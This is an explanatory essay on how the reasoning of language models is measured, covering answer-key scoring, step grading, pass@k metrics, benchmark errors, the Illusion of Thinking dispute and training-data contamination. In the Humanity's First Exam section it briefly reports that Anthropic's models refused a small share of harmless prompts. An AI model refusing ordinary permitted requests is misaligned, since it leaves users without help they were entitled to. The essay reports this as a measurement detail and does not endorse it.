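# Measuring the Quality of Machine Reasoning: Benchmarks, Human Judgement and Downstream Tasks

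## Reasoning quality and the three ways of judging it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A reasoning model is a language model that is also trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes such systems as mainstream since early 2025. It attributes their gains in hard mathematics, coding and science to generating and comparing several answers within the trace before giving a final one. Performance also rises with the amount of computation a model is allowed to use while answering, so the same model can look stronger or weaker depending on how long a tester lets it write.

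People can judge a model's reasoning by its final answer, by the steps it wrote, or by how useful its output is. Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule, and most of them score the final answer. Human judges, usually experts in the subject, read the steps. Downstream tasks show how useful the output is. These are tasks whose result somebody wants for its own sake, such as a software change or a diagnosis.

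Researchers use some of these methods much more than others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some responses by exact match with a stored answer, and 40.7% used only exact match. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and 17.1% used a language model to score responses. Fewer than one in ten set complete real-world tasks. Newer benchmarks may differ.

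### One problem, three verdicts

A problem from the 2002 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how far the three verdicts can part. It asks for all functions f from the real numbers to the real numbers such that

f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y)

for every pair of real numbers x and y. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, a study in which experts graded olympiad solutions by models, use it to illustrate a common failing. The model tries simple forms, notices that f(x) = kx works for a constant k, and stops. The observation is correct, since k(x² − y²) equals x·kx − y·ky. The answer is correct too, because no other functions satisfy the equation. But the problem asked for *all* the functions, and nothing in the attempt rules out some stranger one.

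The missing part is short but takes some ingenuity. AoPS Wiki's *2002 USAMO Problems/Problem 4*, a page in an online collection of competition problems, gives two versions of it. In the first, setting x = y gives f(0) = 0, and replacing y with −y then gives f(−y) = −f(y), so only non-negative numbers still need to be considered. Setting y = 0 gives f(x²) = x f(x), which turns the original equation into f(a − b) + f(b) = f(a). So f is additive, meaning its value at a sum is the sum of its values.

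That would be another tempting place to stop. There are peculiar additive functions that do not have the form kx, however, and the proof has to go back to the original equation to exclude them. With x = t + 1 and y = t, that equation gives

f(2t + 1) = (t + 1) f(t + 1) − t f(t) = f(t) + (t + 1) f(1),

while additivity alone gives f(2t + 1) = 2f(t) + f(1). Comparing the two leaves f(t) = t f(1), which is f(t) = kt with k = f(1).

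An answer key for this problem contains only f(x) = kx, so a program that compares the model's attempt with the key gives it full marks, the same as it would give the complete proof.

An expert grader sees that the model checked one family of functions but gave no argument to rule out others. Ruling them out is nearly the whole problem, so the attempt earns little credit.

The answer is enough for a user who needs any one function with this property, since they can check it in a line, but it gives no support to a user who needs to know that no others exist.

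How much this matters depends on the question. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that on simple school word problems, reaching the right answer is hardly different from solving the problem properly, but that a model can guess the answers to some contest problems. Right answers with bad reasoning traces were common in 2024. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), cites a test set, ProcessBench, in which their rate reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is out of date, but an answer key still cannot detect a bad trace behind a right answer.

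### What can be wrong with a step

Papers on traces use a tangle of overlapping terms for their faults. Lee and Hockenmaier sort these into four criteria: groundedness, validity (called step validity from here on, to keep it apart from the validity of a measurement), coherence and utility. A small example is enough to break each of them. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs, and 6 eggs break; how many whole eggs are left? A sound trace might run:

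1. There are 3 boxes with 12 eggs in each.
2. 3 × 12 = 36, so the shop starts with 36 eggs.
3. 6 eggs break, and 36 − 6 = 30, so 30 are left.

Groundedness means that the trace agrees with the question and any accompanying documents. If step 1 used 4 boxes, the trace would be ungrounded even if the later arithmetic (48, then 42) were correct.

Step validity means that a step follows from what came before it. The step 3 × 12 = 38 is invalid, even though the 3 and the 12 are both right. In mathematics and logic, researchers usually require a correct calculation or deduction, but in work on factual and everyday questions, some accept any step that does not contradict the earlier ones.

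Coherence fails if the model leaves out step 2. The trace then subtracts 6 from 36, which is still valid, but the reader has to work out where the 36 came from. How much a writer may skip is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement that a part of something is present in that something, which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step in a science explanation and another marked as unnecessary.

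Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. Adding a line between steps 2 and 3 to say that 36 is also 6 × 6 would be true and would follow from the earlier steps, but it wouldn't help reach 30. Utility can be scored by checking whether the step belongs to a known correct solution, or by estimating how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. The second method needs only an answer key, but it gives a high score to a bad step that tends to come before right answers.

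It is hard to say which criterion the olympiad attempt breaks. It seems to fail step validity, since "these are all the solutions" does not follow from "these are solutions". Mahdavi and colleagues class this kind of error as a fallacy, "solution by trial-and-error". But Lee and Hockenmaier treat a step as valid if a reader could eventually deduce it from the question, and a reader could deduce this conclusion by doing the algebra the model left out. On that reading the attempt is valid but incoherent, like the egg trace without its second step. The two cases differ in the size of the gap, and since the definitions set no limit on that, graders have to set one.

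Researchers also have to combine the verdicts on individual steps into a score for the whole trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, proposes two such scores, both of which count a valid step as 1 and an invalid step as 0. The step validity rate is the average of these values over the steps of a trace, and the verified solution rate is their product, so a single invalid step brings it to zero. Researchers then average either score over all the traces in a test. A three-step egg trace that has 3 × 12 = 38 and then correctly subtracts 6 from 38 has a step validity rate of two thirds and a verified solution rate of zero.

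Both scores assume that a trace divides neatly into steps and that each step is a firm claim. Graders often split traces at sentences or blank lines, which produces steps of very uneven size. Reasoning models also express doubt, try approaches and retract them. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a wrong step lowers the score even when the model corrects it in the next line, though catching one's own mistakes is part of reasoning well.

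Faithfulness is separate from the four criteria. Some papers use the word for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which groundedness and step validity already cover. Here, a trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. A judge can check the four criteria by reading the question, the trace and the answer key, but cannot check faithfulness that way. A model might reach 30 immediately and then write three correct steps to go with it, while a trace with a mistake in it may accurately record how the model went wrong. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. If someone replaces 36 with 46 and the model still concludes that 30 eggs are left, the answer probably did not depend on the written steps. Researchers dispute how much such tests prove about what traces mean.

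### Whether the measurement is any good

Marking answers, grading steps and trying out the result are all measurements, and psychology has settled terms for judging measurements. One is reliability, which means consistency. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same number each time the same person steps on it. The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity of Measurement* distinguishes consistency over time from consistency between raters, and both matter for language models. A model may answer the same question differently on a second run, and two experts may give the same proof different marks. Bean and colleagues found disagreement between raters in their own review. They had 46 of the papers coded twice, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

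A reliable measurement can still be wrong. *Assessing the reliability of a measurement*, a chapter adapted from textbooks by Matthew Crump and Danielle Navarro, gives the example of someone who weighs themselves while holding a sack of potatoes. The scale shows the same number every time, but that number is not the person's weight. Marking against an answer key can fail in the same way. The program will give the olympiad attempt full marks on every run, but those marks will be wrong if the aim was to measure the ability to prove things.

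A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability it is said to measure. A lack of construct validity is often hard to see from the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's result on AIME would not predict how well it handles large numbers. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if a score on mathematics problems were the same as mathematical ability.

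Criterion validity is easier to check because it concerns a result outside the test. A school mathematics exam has it if the pupils who do well go on to do well in work that needs mathematics. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ask whether models that score well on tests of common sense also do well on downstream tasks that need it. A positive result would be useful even to someone with no view on what common sense is. But it would not establish construct validity, because a generally strong model may do well on both the tests and the tasks for reasons that have little to do with common sense.

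### What counts as reasoning

Assessing a test's construct validity requires a definition of what the test is meant to measure, and people do not agree on what reasoning is. Nwadike and colleagues offer one definition, which first excludes two other ways of answering a question correctly.

Memorisation means reproducing, nearly word for word, text the model has seen before. One example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof. Anyone who has met the term "appeal to ignorance" can answer, but the answer is very hard to work out otherwise.

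Comprehension, in a somewhat special sense of the word, means answering a question from learned associations that still hold when the question is reworded. For example, one question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and asks whether he should go to the desert, a race track, an apartment, a roadblock or "populated areas". The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to answer it.

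Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects the question to the answer. The search moves through a series of states. The first comes from the question x, each later state comes from the one before, and the search stops at the first state s that meets a test H(x, s). Both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far, so a fixed five-step recipe does not qualify. In one of their examples, a model must choose the option that identifies the flaw in an argument that a special programme would help all children because it helped the children in a study. The correct option is that many of those children had earlier received some other education. To find it, the model has to test each option against the argument.

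This definition explains why Nwadike and colleagues care about traces. A language model does a fixed amount of layered computation for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot carry out a search of arbitrary length in one step. It can continue the search by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The definition also makes reasoning depend on the model's history as well as on the question. A model trained on three school word problems may have to search for the solution to a fourth, while one trained on ten thousand may solve the next without searching. The proof of the olympiad problem, for example, has been public for years, so a model that had memorised the AoPS page could write out every line and satisfy the strictest grader without any search.

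Other papers define reasoning differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing models that have had no training beyond text prediction, defines it as drawing conclusions from existing information and doesn't mention search. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes informal reasoning, meaning intuitive judgements based on biases and rules of thumb, and embodied reasoning, which depends on interaction with the physical world. Sammy's question could well count as a reasoning question under that definition, although it is exactly the kind of question that Nwadike and colleagues exclude. Some researchers insist that real reasoning requires an internal model of the world to simulate what would happen. Nwadike and colleagues reply that mathematics and formal logic use explicit rules and need no such model.

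*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews the definitions in earlier papers and concludes that the meaning of "reasoning" is not at all clear. It also acknowledges the practical reply that a system which seems to reason is good enough if it produces more correct outputs. That reply is reasonable for a buyer who can check the outputs, but it is less useful to a benchmark designer, who has to decide which questions belong in a test of reasoning. Designers in other areas have the same trouble. In Bean and colleagues' review, 47.8% of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring relied on a contested definition.

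## Scoring final answers against an answer key

To score a model's final answers against an answer key, testers choose the questions, prompt the model, sample one or more responses, extract an answer from each, compare it with the key and average the results. A mistake at any of these steps changes the score, and the final percentage doesn't show where the mistake occurred.

### From question to percentage

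An answer key works best for questions with one short answer, such as a number, a name or a letter, so designers tend to choose those. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but a model can get them right without deriving the answer. It can guess, which works about a quarter of the time with four options, rule out implausible options, or try each option in the question to see which one fits. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested for another shortcut, picking the option that usually goes with the words of the question. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice, and they report strong effects across 16 models. The altered questions may also be harder in themselves, since a model can no longer confirm its result by finding it in the list.

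Next, a program called a harness sends each question to the model along with instructions and settings, such as how long the model may reason and whether it may run code. A wrong setting can make a model look weaker than it is. Early versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how models apply rules with exceptions, reported that GPT-5.4 solved only 7 of 11 problems when set to reason briefly. In a rerun that explicitly requested brief reasoning, it solved all 11. The paper now withdraws the original result and names a harness fault as the most likely cause.

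Models generate text partly at random, so a second attempt at the same question can give a different answer. Testers decide how many attempts to sample and how many tokens (words or parts of words) each may contain. A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer normally scores zero, even if the model would have reached the right one with more tokens.

The harness then has to find the answer in the response. It usually looks in a fixed place, such as the last line, and may pick up the wrong text or nothing if the model puts its answer elsewhere. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of tests that combine pictures and text, the harness could not read an option letter from one small model's output on 154 of 1,500 questions. These questions were not a random sample, so leaving them out could bias the score as much as counting them wrong.

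Many of the errors come from comparing the extracted answer with the key. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" when the key is "4". A physics problem in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key has √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's answer, but the benchmark's program compared the form of the two expressions and gave no credit. Plain text matching can be worse. On NQ-open, a set of factual questions, a string match rejected 37–39% of the answers that an audit counted as right, according to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026).

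Many testers now use a language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent, which removes most of these errors but adds some of the model's own. A plain average of the results gives every question the same weight, including any with a wrong key, and usually counts a refusal or an empty response as wrong.

### Several attempts at one question

Suppose a tester samples n attempts at a question and c of them are right. Three scores summarise the result. In the formulas, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

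pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

If a model gets 6 of 10 attempts right, its pass@1 is 0.60. There are 210 ways to choose four of the ten attempts. Only one choice contains no right attempts, so pass@4 is 1 − 1/210, or 0.995. Fifteen choices contain only right attempts, so pass^4 is 15/210, or 0.07. The same ten responses can therefore make the model look almost perfect or almost completely unreliable, depending on the metric.

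(Simply raising 0.6 to the fourth power would give 0.13. That treats the observed 60% as the model's true success rate, and on average it overstates pass^4 when there are only a few attempts.)

Pass@4 is a fair measure when users can easily check the answers, because one success in four attempts is then enough. Pass^k is more relevant when nobody checks them, as in an automated process that runs the same task thousands of times. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k is hardly worth reporting, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@4 of 68%.

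### Sampling error

Even a perfect key and a perfect grader leave some uncertainty, because the questions are a sample of those that the designer could have asked. For a score p on n independent questions, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. A model that scores 80% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 0.073. The interval is therefore about 14 points either way, from 66% to 94%. Two models could be ten points apart on such a test without giving much reason to think that one is better.

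Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many questions, and narrowing it to one point either way at a score of 80% would take more than 6,000. Sampling the same 30 questions many times only partly reduces the uncertainty, because it averages out the randomness in the model's responses but not the luck of which 30 questions the designer chose. Comparing two models on the same questions is more efficient, since only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better.

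The formula also assumes that questions are independent, and it breaks down near 100%, giving a perfect score an interval of zero width. Other methods give more sensible intervals there. A perfect score on 136 items, for example, is compatible with a true success rate of about 97%.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, examines the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

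The prompts come in families of four. To build a family, the team wrote a seed prompt that tested a single elementary skill and that at least one of five models failed at least once in four attempts. They then wrote four variants, changing names, the order of clauses or details of a picture but keeping the logic the same, though the correct answer could change. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant. This gave 315 families of five prompts. Four people then tried each seed without tools, and the team dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three of them solved. A check for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115. The team then cut one variant from each of the remaining 136 families.

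They sampled six attempts at each prompt. Their main score, family pass^4, is the product of pass^4 over the four prompts in a family, so it estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four at each prompt, all succeed. This measure is severe, since a model that fails just one of its 24 attempts at a family scores only 1/3.

| Model | Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) | All 16 attempts right (family pass^4) |
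|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Much of this widening occurs because small error rates compound over 16 attempts, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern of failures also matters. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success at every attempt, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its failures cluster on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model never solves and half from prompts it solves only sometimes.

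Some failures have little to do with ability. Anthropic's models refused a small share of these harmless prompts, and counting the refusals as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Marking errors seem to be rare. A language model compared the answers with a key or rubric, and another model checked the rejected answers and found that only about 3% might have been right.

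Every prompt is in the set because it caused some model to fail, so the benchmark concentrates on known weaknesses and these figures are not failure rates for easy questions in general. The comparison with people is also incomplete. A single person solved 90.8% of the final seeds, which is below the single-attempt accuracy of the best dozen models on the full set, and nobody asked people to solve every variant four times.

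About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, so reasoning is not the main difficulty either. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its family pass^4 on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Both kinds of failure matter to a user who needs reliable results, but someone measuring how well a model reasons should look at the text tasks separately.

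### When the key is wrong

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a check of its answer key, described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out the 69 on which all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key.

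An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already settled 34 of these disputes. Yue and Vance examined the other 35 and found 29 further errors, leaving six unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it takes from net exports.

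Unanimous disagreement with the key was a very reliable sign of an error here, but it missed many errors. The 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among the questions compared. Together the two reviews found at least 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions, which is enough to matter when the best models score above 90%.

The method would be riskier on a harder test, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their errors were unrelated. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers agreed. According to the key, the unanimous answer was wrong in 13.4% of these cases on MedQA, an established medical test,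 and in 79.0% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Agreement among models is a good way to choose which questions people should review, but it cannot replace their review.

Experts have found far more errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers. It adds that the original expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

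Ansari and colleagues at Yale did the same for physics. They took 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and had physicists review the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists found a faulty question or answer key in 86 cases, a correct answer that the grader had rejected in four, and a real mistake by the model in only eight. After the team removed the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score in a fresh evaluation was 78.7%, up from 47.3%.

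The higher score is only as sound as the experts' judgement that the removed questions were faulty, since removing 86 zeros from 202 scores would lift an average of 47% to 82% without any change in the model's answers. And because the experts reviewed only failures, they would have missed any wrong key that matched the model's wrong answer. The team's work on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, avoids both problems. The physicists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed one, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This suggests that the faults were real and had hidden a good deal of the model's ability.

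The remaining errors show that scoring against an answer key also gives no credit for partial progress. One problem requires the sum of three numbers called symmetry factors. In all four attempts, the model correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead. It scored zero, the same as a model that got every step wrong.

Faulty answer keys do not necessarily change which model looks best. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared 12 models on medical questions. One language model searched for faulty keys, and a second reviewer tried to defend them. Removing the 125 questions whose keys both rejected raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged, though no clinician had confirmed that those keys were wrong. Faulty keys probably do more harm when someone treats a score as an absolute measure of ability, for example to argue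 that models still cannot do physics.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Puzzles seem to avoid the trouble with answer keys, since a program can check any solution against the rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Checker Jumping swaps two rows of pieces, River Crossing takes pairs of people across a river in a small boat with rules about who may be left with whom, and Blocks World rearranges stacks of blocks. The team could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces. They sampled 25 attempts per model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

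Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit and had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

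Critics replied within weeks that the scorer had produced much of the collapse. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that long solutions may exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, which is too many. This is correct but explains only the failures on the largest puzzles. Most of the models failed before nine disks, and a full solution for nine takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models chose to cut their lists short, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". A scorer that requires every move cannot distinguish that choice from an inability to continue.

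Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, as it did in the Apple team's tests. Every model scored zero on these puzzles, whatever it wrote. The objection invalidates the results for those sizes, but not for the other three puzzles or smaller versions of River Crossing. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that the model o4-mini, working without tools, also failed the five-pair puzzle, which is solvable. It sometimes confidently declared a solvable puzzle impossible.

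They also object that small errors add up over a long solution. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of completing 8,191 moves without a mistake. At 99% per move, the chance of a perfect solution is 93% for three disks (7 moves) but 8% for eight disks (255 moves). A graph of these chances would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same. A steady error rate does not explain why the traces became shorter, but it shows that a sudden fall in the score need not mean a sudden loss of ability. Khan and colleagues also criticize the Apple team for giving average scores without confidence intervals.

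Both replies also tried other ways of setting the puzzles. Lawsen objected to the demand for a complete list of moves and asked instead for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Several models succeeded in nearly all their attempts, but there were too few attempts for a firm conclusion. Khan and colleagues objected that the Apple team had not let the models write and run code, so they let o4-mini do both. It tested its first plan, found that it failed, and went on to solve River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. The River Crossing result is more convincing, because the program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory.

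Part of the remaining dispute is about what the test was meant to measure. Even when the Apple team gave the models a correct procedure for Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same puzzle size. So the difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure without error, not in discovering one. Someone who defines reasoning as the search for a solution can say this wasn't a failure of reasoning. But Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

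The models in the study are now obsolete. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk in the training of older models and that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem. He offered no new scores on the puzzles but said it would be interesting to revisit them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher at Arizona State University, thinks the study exposed a limit on how many steps a model can follow, which newer models have raised unevenly. Neither view has direct support from these puzzles without a rerun that removes the impossible ones and reports uncertainty. The age of the result is also a reason to doubt it. Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports that most had vanished or weakened within 15 months of publication.

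### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported on 52 benchmarks. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and another 32% from 2024. They also found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, which makes it hard to follow progress on any one test for long.

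*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that Humanity's Last Exam was built from harder questions because models had passed 90% on MMLU. But hard questions are also hard to check, and the physics audit suggests that much of the apparent room for improvement on the new test came from faulty questions. Errors in the answer key also distort scores on a saturated test. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 98%, and a model can get closer to 100% only by reproducing the errors, perhaps because its training data contained the key.

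Models may score highly because they have improved or because the questions were in their training data, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. Humanity's First Exam requires repeated success, which spreads the scores out again without harder questions, but it then ranks the models by consistency.

Small differences between high scores also need a statistical test before anyone reads them as differences in ability. Only about 16% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks used such a test to compare models.

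## Benchmark contamination and tests with altered questions

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its questions, or close variants of them, appear in the model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Some of the model's correct answers then come from exposure to those questions, so its score overstates how well it would do on new ones.

Suppose a model would get 60% of a benchmark's questions right if it had seen none of them. In fact a fifth of the questions were in its training data, and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its reported score is

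0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 48% + 19% = 67%.

A tester who knew which fifth the model had seen could leave those questions out and recover the 60%. Usually nobody outside the company knows, and the company may not know either. The calculation also assumes that seeing some of the questions doesn't improve the model's answers to the rest, which is doubtful.

### How questions reach a model

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because Olmo's developers publish its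 training data, so the finding does not show that Olmo is more contaminated than models with secret training data.

Soft contamination comes from texts that share a question's content but not its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of the much larger first-stage data, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. One MBPP problem asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one, and the training data contained such a function with different code and a different description. Because exercises like this are standard in programming courses,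 it is hard to draw a line between contamination and ordinary education.

A developer can also train a model heavily on the same type of task without copying any test question. Thousands of newly written school word problems will teach the model the format and the usual tricks, much as coaching does for a student before an exam. The resulting score is fair evidence that the model can solve school word problems, but poor evidence about its reasoning in general. It also can't be compared fairly with the score of a model that had no such training.

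Contamination can also occur during the test itself, when a model with web access finds the question online together with its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six medical benchmarks and mainly Tongyi DeepResearch, a model that searches the web and reads pages before answering. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the model came across the answer for about 24% of the questions and got over 95% of those right. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another old test.

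Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the model's score on the whole set (24.8%) and its score on the questions whose search results contained no suspicious web address (20.8%). But the two groups may differ in difficulty. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the model scored higher on the questions that had no suspicious results. The model found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most. Searching raised its score on the 149 questions by about nine points, so most of the gain probably came from legitimate research.

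### Detecting exposure

Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of text that also occur in the benchmark, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters, and removing what they find. This catches copies but misses almost all other duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, the best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. These figures may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and removed some of the easy cases.

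Outsiders who cannot see a model's training data sometimes search the web for the benchmark questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them. A question's presence on the web shows only that a model could have trained on it.

Other methods use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each successive piece of a text, which tend to be higher for text it was trained on. Min-K% examines the least probable words in a passage, because an unfamiliar passage usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability. But predictable text also gets high probabilities, whether or not the model was trained on it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tested such methods on 13 models with known training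 data. Given one dataset that a model had been trained on and one that it had not, Min-K% correctly identified the training dataset 78.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

This kind of test fails when a model has seen the questions in translation. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions and then tested them in English. All four improved, one of them from 57.7% to 69.0%, but a refined version of Min-K% did no better than chance at identifying the questions they had seen. Some of the improvement may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, since the study had no comparison models trained on unrelated Arabic questions.

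Masked-option guessing works without access to probabilities. The tester hides one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is correct and asks it to write the hidden text. A model that has never seen the question should rarely reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this on six models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases. When matching half the words counted as a success, the figure rose to 45.8%. After adding a second test, in which the model fills in a missing word in the question, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

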